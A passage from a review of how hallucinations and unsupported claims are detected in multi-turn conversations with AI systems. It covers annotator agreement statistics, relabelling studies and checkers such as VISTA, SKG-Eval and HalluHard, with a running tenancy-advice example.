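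*CharDuplex* (2026), a paper about voice assistants that play a character, includes a more suitable rule in its prompt for checking synthetic training data. A model audits each whole conversation and must trace every private or current claim by the character to the character's instructions or an earlier user turn. Facts about the user must come from the user. Later dialogue can't justify a claim that had no support when the character made it. Under this rule, the tenancy assistant could repeat the date of the text because the tenant gave it.

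The datasets also provide little evidence about claims that depend on other claims. Park and Zubiaga found many pronouns in DialFact, but a pronoun only requires the checker to work out who or what a claim is about, whereas the tenancy's end date depends on whether an earlier claim was correct. In mtRAG, only 120 of the 675 later questions in the search test couldn't be understood without the conversation. Lewis and colleagues tested VISTA on AIS, BEGIN, FaithDial and FADE. In the first three, earlier turns don't count as support, so VISTA's record of verified claims could help mainly by revealing contradictions.

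Newer data doesn't necessarily fill this gap. *TRILOGUE* (2026) contains spoken dialogues in three languages for testing fact-checkers. It audited its labels with a prompt to judge each turn independently, using only the turn itself and one article. Questions without factual assertions don't count as worth checking, so the tenant's "when does it end?" might be skipped, although it presupposes that the text ended the tenancy.

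Finally, the conversations are short. FaithDial's average nine utterances, and the longest in DiaHalu have ten rounds. For the QReCC part of the AIS study, Rashkin and colleagues used only conversations of up to five turns. The Ubuntu support chats in which people misunderstood each other were much longer. A checker could do well on most of these datasets without having to find something a user said 30 messages earlier.

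## Why do annotators disagree about support?

Researchers score automatic checkers against human labels, but people often disagree about whether a source supports a reply. Some disagreements are mistakes, and others come from questions the instructions left open, such as whether "Adams" in a document has to be John Adams. Before looking at causes, it helps to know how far the agreement in a dataset exceeds chance.

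### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters each judge 100 claims. They both mark 90 as supported and disagree about the other 10, so their raw agreement is 90%. But because nearly all their labels are "supported", two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would agree about as often.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed, here 10 out of 100, or 0.10. $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect by chance. To find it, put all 200 labels into one pool. Of these, 190 say "supported" (180 from the agreed claims and 10 from the disputed ones) and 10 say "not supported". The probability that two labels drawn from the pool differ is

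$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 190 \times 10}{200 \times 199} \approx 0.0955,$$

which gives

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{0.10}{0.0955} \approx -0.05.$$

The raters disagreed slightly more often than they would by chance. If they had instead agreed that 45 claims were supported and 45 were not, with the same 10 disputes, there would be 100 labels of each kind. Raw agreement would still be 90%, but $D_e$ would be about 0.50 and alpha about 0.80.

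The raters never agreed that a claim lacked support, so their labels give no evidence that they can recognise an unsupported claim. The negative value doesn't show that they were careless, though, and they may well be right about all 90 claims.

In the AIS study, raters of Wizard of Wikipedia replies agreed 93% of the time on whether they could interpret a reply and 88% of the time on whether the source supported it. Yet alpha was lower for the first question (0.60) than for the second (0.79), because the raters could interpret nearly every reply.

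### Raters who agree with each other

Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time annotators and collected five judgments per reply. The annotators' agreement on whether the source supported the reply, measured by alpha, was 0.76 for QReCC and 0.79 for Wizard of Wikipedia. Two of the researchers then acted as experts, judging 50 QReCC examples separately and discussing them until they reached a consensus. Alpha between individual annotators and this consensus was only 0.54. Their raw agreement with the consensus was 78%, compared with 89% among themselves.

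Most of these disagreements about support were over names. In one example, a user asks about a charity that John Mayer works for, and the system replies that John Mayer created the Back to You fund in 2002. The document says that "mayer" created it. In another, the reply says that John Adams began reading law under James Putnam in 1756, and the document says that "adams" did. The raters accepted both replies, but the experts rejected them.

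The experts may not have been right. The first passage later mentions auctions of "exclusive john mayer items". The second opens with captions for portraits of John Adams and Abigail Smith Adams, and most readers would assume that he was the one studying law in 1756. But the instructions told annotators not to assume anything beyond what the text conveys, and the experts applied that rule more strictly.

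The same problem can also make raters disagree. One reply credits Ann Veneman, a former US agriculture secretary, with an award, but the document identifies the recipient only as "she" and "veneman". Three of the five raters rejected the reply and two accepted it.

Alpha among raters therefore measures whether they share a standard, which may not be the one the researchers had in mind. These raters learned the task together by writing out their reasons during a pilot, getting feedback on common errors, and sending in difficult cases, which the researchers settled and added to the guidelines. Rashkin and colleagues say consistency matters most when the scores are used to rank systems. Raters who are all equally lenient will make every system look better than it is, but they can still rank the systems correctly.

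Dziri and colleagues report an alpha of 0.7 for BEGIN, but only for the three broad labels. They dropped the finer ones (unsupported, contradictory and off-topic) after their pilot. The reply that credited *Pokémon* to Ringo Starr shows why the finer labels were hard to tell apart. Its claim that the series has 100 episodes is contradictory, because the number in the evidence is over 750. Its claim that the series first appeared in 1952 is unsupported, because that date isn't in the evidence. An annotator who has to choose one label for the whole reply could defend either.

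### Two attempts at relabelling

Lewis and colleagues tested the older labels by having people judge some of the same replies again, claim by claim. They took 140 conversations, containing 227 turns to label, from AIS, BEGIN, FaithDial and FADE. A language model split each turn into claims, and three linguistics students could edit, delete or add claims. The students gave each claim one of five labels: verifiable, contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope (mainly opinions and personal experience) or abstention (such as "I don't know").

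The result was 888 claims with an alpha of 0.832. This is high for a five-way choice, but the alpha covers only claims that matched across annotators, so it doesn't reflect cases where two students listed different claims for a turn.

The new labels often contradicted the old ones. If a turn counts as supported only when every claim in it is verifiable, the comparison looks like this:

| | New label: supported | New label: not supported |
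|---|---|---|
| **Original label: supported** | 30 | 52 |
| **Original label: not supported** | 8 | 137 |

The verdict changed for 60 turns (26.4%), and 86.7% of the changes were to "unverifiable". Of the 82 turns that the original datasets marked as supported, the students agreed with that label for only 30. Treating the old and new labels as two raters gives an alpha of about 0.32.

Of the 52 turns that lost their support, 34 contained unsupported or contradicted claims, and 18 were mainly subjective or uncertain statements. Lewis and colleagues count all 52 as errors in the original datasets. That seems fair for the 34, but the other 18 are errors only if opinions and admissions of ignorance should count against a reply, which is a matter of policy.

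They also caution that claim-by-claim checking may not be the whole explanation. It may have led the students to read more carefully, but different instructions or task framing could also have produced more "unverifiable" labels. The scoring also made turns more likely to fail, because turns averaged 3.9 claims and one bad claim was enough to fail a turn. The sample isn't representative, because the researchers deliberately included conversations in which a model had found abstentions or contradictions.

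A second relabelling project changed labels in the opposite direction. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and ran four language models on them. People then examined the 344 examples where a model disagreed with the human label and its reasoning satisfied three LLM judges. They found 117 mislabelled (6.7% of the whole collection) and 159 ambiguous (9.1%). Both are minimum figures, because nobody checked examples where the models agreed with the label.

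Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples raised the number of supported examples from 872 to 897 and lowered the number of unsupported ones from 869 to 693. On balance, the original labels were too strict, whereas the students working for Lewis and colleagues found them too lenient.

The benchmarks were different, but the tasks may also have influenced people's judgments differently. The students looked for support for each claim in a list. The annotators in the second project read a model's argument that the existing label was wrong and decided whether the argument was correct. Reading a good argument for a verdict may make the verdict easier to accept. The new labels in either project are not necessarily better than the old ones.

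### Where the disagreements come from

**Unclear references** are a common cause. Among the ambiguous examples that Seo and colleagues set aside, the largest group (37.7%) had documents with incomplete or indirect information, such as a missing full name. Conversations add references that depend on earlier turns. In FaithDial, a wizard talks about the Chainsmokers and then says "the EDM-pop duo" had a breakthrough with the song "#Selfie". This claim appears almost word for word in the document, but the original label was "unverifiable". Lewis and colleagues think the annotator probably ignored the earlier turn and so didn't know which duo was meant.

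Annotators also disagree because their **background knowledge** differs. One example from Seo and colleagues depends on knowing that the Red Devils are Manchester United. A football fan would see support for the statement, but somebody else might think the Red Devils are a different team.

Shared knowledge can also hide the problem, because annotators who all know the same fact may not notice they are using it. Ding and colleagues found a case in FaithBench, an earlier set of labelled summaries. The passage describes a Booker Prize shortlist in the prize's 46th year, and the summary calls it the 2014 shortlist. Every annotator marked the summary consistent with the passage, although it doesn't give the year.

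Estimates of how much disagreement comes from outside knowledge vary widely. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, outside knowledge was the main cause in 20.1% of the ambiguous examples. In the summaries that Ding and colleagues labelled, about 9% of sentences needed outside knowledge and under 1% had ambiguous wording, so outside knowledge accounted for nearly all of the doubtful cases. The gap may partly arise because Ding and colleagues have no separate label for incomplete documents or rounded numbers.

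**Charitable reading** means giving the speaker the benefit of the doubt. In the AIS study, the raters were more charitable than the experts. In *SimInter* (2026), which describes a system for simulating users of recommender systems, two of the three annotators accepted a paraphrase as support. The third apparently wanted something close to the exact words and marked only 24.8% of claims as fully supported. The annotators disagreed most consistently over whether claims were "supported" or "partially supported", and the instructions did not specify how much explicit evidence "supported" required.

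Annotators can disagree when **opinions and personal remarks** share a sentence with a fact. In one conversation relabelled for a study by Lewis and colleagues, a wizard claims to be an engineer who knows a little accounting, and says the modern field began in 1494. The year is in the document, so a rater who judges the whole turn may check it and pass the turn, but a rater who judges each claim will find no source for the wizard's job. About a quarter of all the claims in that study were out of scope, so this problem is not rare.

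The last cause is **different evidence rules**. If one rater accepts a tenant's word that the landlord agreed to a text and another accepts only the tenancy agreement, they will disagree even though they understand the claim identically. A clear rule will help them, but more careful reading won't. Valjakka and colleagues told two annotators to judge factual correctness and explained when to consult outside sources. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.808 on 300 answers. (Cohen's kappa is another chance-corrected measure for two raters, on much the same scale as alpha.) Those were single questions with short answers, so the figure may be hard to match in a long conversation.

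### Error or legitimate disagreement?

Claim 4 of the tenancy conversation was that notice by text is valid because the landlord agreed to it, although the tenancy agreement asks for a signed letter. Imagine that five raters judge the claim against the agreement and the tenant's messages:

- One marks it as supported, having overlooked the words "by signed letter".
- Two mark it as contradicted, because a text is not a signed letter.
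- Two mark it as lacking evidence, because the agreement doesn't rule out a waiver.

The first rater made an error and would probably change the label after seeing the words. The other four read everything correctly but disagree about whether a requirement contradicts an exception that it doesn't mention. Showing them the document again won't settle that, but the instructions could, for instance by reserving "contradicted" for claims that can't be true if the document is true.

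Suppose a sixth rater is a housing lawyer who knows that local law allows landlords to accept notice by text. The lawyer marks the claim as supported, as the first rater did, but has a good reason. Whether the label is right depends on whether the rules allow specialist knowledge. If they don't, the lawyer has broken a rule despite being right about the law.

A practical test is to show raters each other's reasons and see which disagreements remain. Seo and colleagues did something similar with 344 difficult examples. Two annotators examined each example, and at first they agreed on only 52.4%. The researchers then reviewed 171 of the cases where the answers conflicted, to separate mistakes from real ambiguity. Such a review adds time to annotation that was already slow. Each example had taken about four minutes, compared with about 73 seconds for each conversational example by the end of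 the AIS study.

### What to do with a split vote

The usual way to settle disagreements is by majority vote. BEGIN does this and drops replies that all three annotators labeled differently, which removes some of the hardest cases from the test. On claim 4, none of the three labels has a majority among the original five raters. Merging "contradicted" and "lacking evidence" into "not supported" makes the vote four to one, and the misreading does not affect the result.

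Voting works well against occasional slips but poorly on close cases. Suppose that 60% of all potential raters would reject a reply such as the one about Ann Veneman and 40% would accept it. A panel of five raters chosen at random would still accept it about 32% of the time:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.4^3\,0.6^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.4^4\,0.6 + 0.4^5 \approx 0.32.$$

If a dataset publishes only the winning label, readers can't tell that another panel of annotators might well have decided differently.

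Voting can also make labels look more reliable than they are. In *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), a test of long answers in multi-turn dialogues, three annotators labelled 1,687 items. Their kappa with each other was 0.62, but their average kappa with the majority label was 0.80, which the paper presents as evidence that the majority labels are highly consistent with each expert's judgment. Most of this increase is automatic, because when two annotators outvote a third, two of the three pairs disagree but only one of the three annotators disagrees with the majority. Comparing annotators with the majority therefore halves the gap between 0.62 and 1, giving a kappa of about 0.81.

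In adjudication, someone examines the disputed cases and decides, usually after hearing the raters' reasons. This can correct an error even when most raters have made it. The students in the VISTA study used the majority label and discussed a claim only when all three disagreed, so a mistake shared by two of them would have stood. However, the adjudicator's own preference may become the label. On claim 4, an adjudicator could fairly correct the rater who missed the signed letter, but choosing between "contradicted" and "lacking evidence" means making a rule, which should then be added to the guidelines.

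The third option is to keep every rater's label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that majority labels teach models to be falsely certain about ambiguous cases, and proposes training on the full distribution of labels instead. For testing, *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) scores models separately on the items annotators agreed on and the items they disputed. Rashkin and colleagues likewise suggest that users of AIS might separate unanimous cases from the rest. This matters when comparing checkers, because MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, dropped from second place to fifth out of nine when Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples.

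Much of the case for keeping distributions comes from tasks such as detecting hate speech, where people's values differ and there may be no single right answer. Support is less subjective. A rater who missed the words "by signed letter" in the tenancy agreement doesn't represent a minority view worth preserving. A distribution also records that misreading in the same way as the lawyer's judgment.

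Researchers also cannot safely treat the leftover errors as random noise. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, found that wrong training labels significantly harmed detectors when the errors depended on the example, unlike errors scattered at random. Errors caused by missing names or specialist knowledge are likely to be harmful in this way because they repeatedly affect the same sorts of claims.

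Language models are not yet a substitute for a panel of people. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that, in recent work, the spread of models' labels only partly matched human disagreement, and the match varied by model. Some datasets already publish the human votes. The SHROOM competitions on detecting hallucinations, for example, released the individual labels from five annotators. Such votes would be much more useful with a short reason beside each label. For claim 4, a later user could then discard the misreading, keep the dispute over "contradicted", and decide whether the lawyer's knowledge should count.

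## How accurate are automatic checkers on conversations?

One recent checker, using GPT-5 to read the text, agrees with human labels on 87% of the replies in one dataset but only 60% in another. The checker and the labels both contribute to that gap, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate their effects.

### Five kinds of checker

The oldest automatic checks count shared words. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, designed for translation and summarisation, score a reply highly if its wording matches the source, so a false reply can easily score higher than a correct one. The tenancy agreement in the running example contains the sentence "Notice is 28 days, by signed letter." The false reply "Notice is 10 days, by signed letter" shares six of its seven words with that sentence, while the correct reply "You need to write four weeks ahead" shares none.

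Entailment models are classifiers trained on pairs of sentences to predict whether the first guarantees the second, contradicts it or does neither. To check a reply, a researcher uses the source as the first sentence and the reply as the second.

Q², a question-based check, generates a question from the reply, looks for the answer in the source and compares it with the reply's answer. If the reply says "the tenancy ends on 31 May", the question might be "When does the tenancy end?", and the agreement contains no answer.

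FActScore (2023) splits a long text into short claims, checks each one against a trusted source and reports the share that pass. An LLM judge usually reads the source and the whole reply together and follows the rules in its prompt. Many newer checkers combine the two approaches. The judge in *HalluHard* (2026), for instance, checks, for each claim, whether the cited reference is correct and supports it.

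### What the older metrics rewarded

Dziri and colleagues used BEGIN to test eight metrics available at the time. Supported replies usually scored higher than unsupported ones, but the scores overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate the two.

The replies were then grouped by how much text each had copied from its source. On every metric in this comparison, unsupported replies that copied long phrases scored higher on average than supported replies that paraphrased. Q² at least distinguished supported paraphrases from unsupported ones, although it couldn't tell a bland reply from an unsupported one.

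The entailment models also did badly. The best had an F1 score of about 46 out of 100 across BEGIN's three labels, after training on 8,000 examples made for the purpose. Models trained on a standard entailment dataset scored around 35. Part of the problem was that the researchers treated the entailment label "contradiction" as "not attributable" and "neither" as "generic". A reply that adds a detail missing from the source doesn't contradict it, so an entailment model that correctly answered "neither" got the BEGIN label wrong.

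Automatic checkers were less accurate when the sources were longer. In CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, which supply much more evidence per reply than Wizard of Wikipedia, the checkers gave supported and unsupported replies almost the same scores. The collections also differ in subject and style, so length may not be the only cause.

### How VISTA checks a turn

VISTA, which Lewis and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, takes the assistant's turns in order:

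1. A language model extracts claims from the turn, using the earlier conversation to work out what the turn means.
2. The model compares each claim with the reference text for that turn and with a store of earlier claims, and marks it as verified or unverifiable.
3. The model sorts the unverifiable claims into four categories.
4. The system adds some of the claims to the store for use in later turns.

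The examples below come from VISTA's prompts, and several involve a virtual museum guide.

| Label | Example | Does it enter the store? |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Big Science Park is an outdoor laboratory. | Yes |
| Out of scope | The guide's favourite painter is Claude Monet. | Yes |
| Contradicted | Big Science Park is an indoor laboratory. | No |
| Lacking evidence | The Cleveland Guardians are the only baseball team in Ohio. | No |
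| Abstention | The guide doesn't know how many dog breeds there are. | No |

VISTA extracts claims only from the assistant's turns. The user's messages help it interpret those turns, but they don't enter the store, and the verification prompt normally leaves them out. A fact about the user can therefore enter the store only if the assistant repeats it. In one of the prompt's examples, a guide says "Hello Marie, welcome to COSI", which yields the claim that the user's name is Marie. A document about the museum won't confirm the name. The claim still enters the store if the model labels it out of scope, but not if the model labels it as lacking evidence.

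Storing out-of-scope claims could cause unchecked claims to be marked as verified later, because the verification prompt lists everything in the store as background knowledge without marking which claims passed a check. For example, if an assistant claims to have parents from Kentucky, the claim is out of scope the first time. If the assistant repeats it two turns later, the model could find it in the store and mark it as verified.

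### Accuracy on four datasets

Lewis and colleagues compared VISTA with FActScore and a plain LLM judge. For this test, VISTA counted a turn as supported only if it verified every claim in the turn. The table gives the percentage of turns on which each method matched the original label.

| Dataset | Turns | GPT-5: VISTA | GPT-5: FActScore | GPT-5: LLM judge | GPT-4o: VISTA | GPT-4o: FActScore | GPT-4o: LLM judge |
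|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | 500 | 60.2 | 59.2 | 57.4 | 63.0 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| BEGIN | 500 | 87.2 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 83.2 | 65.8 | 70.4 |
| FaithDial | 2,229 | 79.5 | 67.0 | 64.7 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 60.4 |
| FADE | 639 | 63.4 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 55.9 | 61.8 |

VISTA came first in every row, and its lead was often larger with small open models. The main exception among the eight models was Llama-70B. With that model, the plain judge did slightly better than VISTA on BEGIN and FaithDial, but the difference was not significant.

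The GPT-5 figures need some caution because they don't match an appendix that counts the turns only one of the two methods got right. On AIS, the appendix lists 61 such turns for VISTA and 77 for the judge, which would put the judge ahead. On FaithDial, the counts imply that VISTA leads by about 6.5 percentage points, not the 14.9 in the table. GPT-4o's counts match its accuracies, so its results are safer to rely on.

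On AIS, GPT-5's lead over the other two methods isn't statistically significant, and 60% is poor for a yes-or-no question. Lewis and colleagues don't explain this result directly, but a mismatch between VISTA's rules and the AIS labels is a more likely cause than the difficulty of the task. If the task were simply difficult, a stronger model should do better, yet with VISTA, GPT-5 beat the much weaker Mistral-7B by less than 2 points on AIS, compared with 15 on BEGIN. VISTA accepts only claims with direct support, and one bad claim fails the whole turn, whereas the AIS raters could be lenient, for example by accepting "mayer" as John Mayer. The students who relabelled some of this data for the VISTA study also rejected many of the old "supported" labels.

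VISTA with GPT-5 matched the students' labels on 92.5% of turns. This is less impressive than it sounds, because answering "not supported" every time would have scored 83.3%. Llama-70B scored 79.7%, below that baseline.

The results for single claims are a better guide to whether the store can be trusted. GPT-5 marked 444 claims as verified, and the students disagreed about 59 of them (13%). With Llama-70B, they disagreed about 191 of 593 (32%). In a live conversation, all of these disputed claims would enter the store and could then support later claims.

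### What removing parts of VISTA shows

To see which parts of the method mattered, Lewis and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran the FaithDial test again, using DeepSeek-V3:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full VISTA | 81.70% |
| No stored claims during verification | 81.74% |
| No earlier conversation during extraction | 77.24% |
| No worked examples in the prompts | 70.17% |

Removing the store changed the total by one turn out of 2,229. This doesn't show that memory is useless, because FaithDial doesn't count earlier turns as support. If a checker correctly finds support in one, the dataset may count that as a mistake.

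In one FaithDial conversation, the wizard says that everyone called Elvis Presley the king of rock and roll, and VISTA adds the claim to its store. Later the wizard compares Elvis with Michael Jackson, the king of pop. The document for that turn is about Jackson and confirms only his title. VISTA can verify the claim about Elvis from the store, but without the store it marks the claim as lacking evidence. Lewis and colleagues say that such cases are rare in current datasets but expect them to become more common as conversations get longer.

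The conversation history matters much more during extraction, where removing it lowered performance by about 4.5 points. Even when one snippet contains all the evidence, a checker has to identify who "he" refers to before it can look him up.

Removing the worked examples caused the largest loss, 11.5 points. The plain judge in the main comparison had no examples, so part of VISTA's lead over it may come from a more detailed prompt. Still, VISTA without examples scored 70.2% on FaithDial with this model, compared with 55.5% for the judge.

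### Finding contradictions

A second test measured how well VISTA detects when a speaker contradicts something they said earlier. It used 500 dialogues without documents, half of which contained a contradiction. The table gives F1 scores for detecting these contradictions.

| Model | Default VISTA | With full history | With history but no store | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 89.1 |
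| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 76.2 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 19.1 | 67.0 |

By default, VISTA with GPT-5 caught only 15% of the contradictions. Lewis and colleagues think that isolated claims lose the clues that show two statements conflict. For example, two claims that put the assistant's brother in different places could be about two brothers, but a reader of the whole conversation knows there is only one.

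The lack of documents may also have lowered accuracy. Without a document, VISTA can't verify an ordinary factual claim, so it stores the claim only if the model labels it out of scope. If the model instead labels the claim as lacking evidence, VISTA discards it and has nothing to compare the later statement with.

Adding the full conversation to the verification and sorting prompts fixed most of this. But with GPT-5 the plain judge was still slightly better, so a strong model that can read the whole dialogue doesn't seem to need the claims separated for this task. The store still helped weaker models, especially DeepSeek. Llama scored 67.0 as a judge, barely above the 66.7 it would get by flagging every dialogue.

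Extraction can also omit the main point of a reply. Lewis and colleagues tested whether VISTA could recognise abstentions, and it was right 90.6% of the time. In one error, a user asked for other people's passwords and the assistant refused. The extraction step produced nine claims, mostly about privacy and account recovery, but left out the refusal.

### A graph of earlier statements

*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) checks consistency differently. A language model turns each statement into a triple, such as (skipping breakfast, slows, metabolism), and adds it to a graph. Fixed rules then compare new triples with old ones about the same subject, checking for added negations, opposite verbs, changed numbers and values that can't both be true.

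Each conflict gets a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, and the turn's logical coherence is

$$S^{\text{log}} = 1 - \max c.$$

If the assistant later says that skipping breakfast has no effect on metabolic rate, the negation rule fires with a confidence of 0.95, leaving a coherence of 0.05. The turn's overall score also includes relevance to the question (0.80 here) and connection to the earlier conversation (1):

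$$0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.2 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.615.$$

The pass mark is 0.60, so a flat contradiction would narrowly pass. To prevent that, SKG-Eval caps the score at 0.40 whenever coherence falls below 0.60.

The cap can also penalize harmless turns. In the same worked example, the assistant remarks that carbohydrates are the body's preferred fuel. The remark contradicts nothing, but a rule against drifting off topic lowers the coherence to 0.55. The turn should fail under the stated rule, although Shil and Samui describe it as passing.

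SKG-Eval also accounts for users changing their minds. If a user says "please change the slogan", the system ignores the old slogan when it looks for conflicts in that turn. It reports each conflict with the two statements involved and the rule that triggered it, so a person can check it quickly.

SKG-Eval's scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with human quality ratings on sessions from a benchmark of long conversations, compared with 0.61 for a GPT-4o judge that read the full history. In a separate test of contradictions and drift, its mean F1 was 79.8, compared with 60.4 for that judge. But the second test has only six sessions, which Shil and Samui wrote to exercise their own rules, and both comparisons use GPT-4o, an old model.

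The graph costs $0.71 per 1,000 turns, compared with $27.10 for the judge. However, it doesn't compare statements with outside sources, so it doesn't catch a false claim that an assistant repeats consistently throughout a conversation.

*Temporal Graph Network* (Rathore, Aneesh and Singh, 2026) also uses a graph, but this one links turns that follow each other or mention the same things. A trained classifier then judges the whole conversation. The reported results are slightly better than those of existing methods.

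### A judge for voice agents

Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, test voice agents that rebook flights, handle staff requests and fix IT problems. Their faithfulness judge is Claude Opus 4.6 with a long prompt. It reads the whole conversation, including tool calls and results, along with the agent's instructions and the current date. It looks for five kinds of failure:

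- calling a tool with invented details
- misreporting what a tool returned
- breaking the agent's instructions
- acting on an ambiguous request without asking
- telling the user something that has no source

Unlike VISTA, this judge accepts what the user says as a source. It also accepts simple arithmetic and reasonable general knowledge, such as how early passengers usually have to check in. It rates each kind of failure from 1 (serious) to 3 (none), and the lowest rating becomes the score for the conversation. Severity depends on the consequences, so an invented booking code usually gets a 2 if the agent only used it to look something up, but a 1 if the agent used it to cancel a flight.

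The judge rated 83.9% of 137 development examples correctly, compared with 81.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 70.8% for GPT-5.2. The judge's score is probably too high because Bogavelli and colleagues used the same examples to improve the prompt and choose the model. The answer key was also based partly on the three models' own ratings. When all three gave the same rating, it was counted as correct, and people decided only the cases where the models disagreed.

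A new set of 63 conversations provided a better test. Two linguists rated each conversation. The judge's ratings agreed with theirs (a kappa of 0.84) more than the linguists' ratings agreed with each other (0.74). But the linguists had read the ratings and reasoning of all three candidate models before giving their own ratings, because they found it hard to spot subtle failures in long transcripts without help. This may have made their ratings more similar to the judge's.

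### Results from other recent tests

Other studies from 2026 suggest that checkers handle a single source better than a whole conversation. *SimXAI* (2026) used an LLM judge to evaluate assistants that explain a model's predictions. The judge agreed with people about 90% of the time on whether a reply matched the tool's output. For one application, it agreed with them about as often on whether a question depended on the earlier conversation, but for the other, which predicted heart rates, it agreed only 76.6% of the time.

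Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested 14 language models on text and agent transcripts, some with planted errors. The best model detected factual errors in text with about 84% accuracy. On agent transcripts, the best accuracy was 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese. Answering "uncertain" earned half a point, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 50%. Qiu and colleagues point out that models can use what they learned in training to spot a false fact, but have to piece together the context to see that an agent has misread a result.

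Detectors with similar accuracy can also make very different kinds of error. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 808 Korean dialogues about finance, half of them with a planted hallucination. Both the passages and the earlier turns counted as evidence. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B were each about 72% accurate. Llama caught 86% of the hallucinations and Qwen 53%, but Qwen raised far fewer false alarms. A bank that wants to stop bad advice would probably prefer Llama, while a service that interrupts the user at every warning might prefer Qwen.

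### The checkers on the tenancy conversation

With the tenancy agreement as its reference text, VISTA should verify three of the seven claims: the 28 days, the signed letter and the 10 days for the deposit. It would reject both dates because the tenant's "3 May" appears only in a user message. That result is reasonable for the original conversation, but the default version also couldn't confirm a more careful reply, such as "You say your landlord agreed to a text", because the verification prompt doesn't include what the tenant said.

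SKG-Eval wouldn't use the agreement. It might flag the conflict between "notice must be by signed letter" and "notice by text is valid", but only if the language model turned both into triples with similar relations. It wouldn't flag 31 May or 10 June, since no earlier statement conflicts with them.

EVA-Bench's judge would accept the tenant's word on the landlord's agreement and the date of the text. It should then check for a source for the assistant's claim that notice by text is valid. Under a strict reading, it would find none and rate the conversation 1. But it might treat the idea that landlords can generally waive such requirements as general knowledge, and then both dates would pass as arithmetic.

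*TEA-Bench* (2026) tests emotional support assistants that can use tools, and its checker is closest to the documents-and-user rule. After each reply, the checker splits any factual content into small units and looks for support in the user's earlier statements or in tool results. If the agreement had come from a tool, the checker could trace the 28 days to the agreement and 3 May to the tenant, and pass the end date. It could pass the date even if it had flagged "a text is valid" one turn earlier, because the last reply relies on that claim without repeating it.

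## What goes wrong as a conversation grows longer or changes subject?

The tenancy conversation has only three questions, so a checker can easily read all of it. Other conversations are much longer, change subject, or exceed what a model can read at once. Several studies have found that models do worse over multiple turns, but the failures they count differ between studies: a claim with no source, a program that doesn't run, or a statement credited to the wrong person.

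### Real references that don't support the claim

*HalluHard* directly tests whether sources support the claims attributed to them. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Outside the programming tasks, the model being tested has to cite a source for each factual claim.

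The judge searches for each cited source and reads its text, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support it. In one example, a model cites a paper about SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, for the claim that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists as cited, but it says the answers should not change over time.

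Web search fixed many of the wrong references, but not all of the unsupported claims. This table gives percentages for the research questions:

| Model | Wrong reference | Claim not supported by its source | Either failure | Correct reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 | 73.8 | 75.3 | 47.2 |
| The same, with web search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 45.4 |
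| The same, with web search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.6 |

The first two kinds of failure overlap, because a claim with a wrong reference usually fails on content too. The last column, which is the third minus the first, gives the share of claims that cited a real source for something it didn't support. Web search halved that share for Opus but barely changed it for GPT-5.2.

The researchers point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. Opus also cited more encyclopaedia pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more papers, so part of Opus's lead may come from citing pages it could read. Either way, a user who clicks a link and finds a real paper on the right subject has learned little about whether it supports the claim.

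The judge is less reliable on content than on references. On about 120 claims, it matched the consensus of two human annotators 87.9% of the time on content and 97.0% on references. It also counts partly supported claims as failures, so its failure rates are higher than a lenient reader's would be.

### Later turns and later questions

In all three subjects that required citations, the hallucination rate rose in later turns. The researchers think that models build on their own earlier mistakes, since models see the whole conversation each time they answer. As evidence, the researchers counted wrong references from the first turn that reappeared later in the research conversations. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 (20%), and Opus repeated 10 of 256 (4%). The lowest rate among the seven models they counted was just under 4%.

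These repeats show that errors carry over, but not how much of the rise they cause. The follow-up questions also differ from the opening ones. If they concern finer details, they may be harder to answer with a source.

The programming tasks suggest that the questions do matter, because the rate fell as those conversations went on. The judge looked for packages and functions that don't exist. The researchers explain that these conversations start with a broad request, such as building an application, and narrow to something like fixing one function. A narrow problem leaves less room for invented code. The judge also scored each programming response as a whole, so a long first response had more chances to fail.

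All the models tested in *HalluHard* came out between August and December 2025, so the rates are out of date. Newer models did better even within that period. Averaged over the four subjects, the hallucination rate was 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2, both without reasoning or search.

*KnowMT-Bench* avoids the problem of changing questions by asking each of its 801 questions on finance, law and medicine twice. A model answers the question once on its own and once after answering one to four lead-in questions. Any difference between the two answers must then come from the earlier turns.

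The main score, F1, compares the final answer with a reference answer written from reliable sources. It combines $p$, the share of the model's statements that the reference answer supports, with $r$, the share of the necessary facts that the answer includes.

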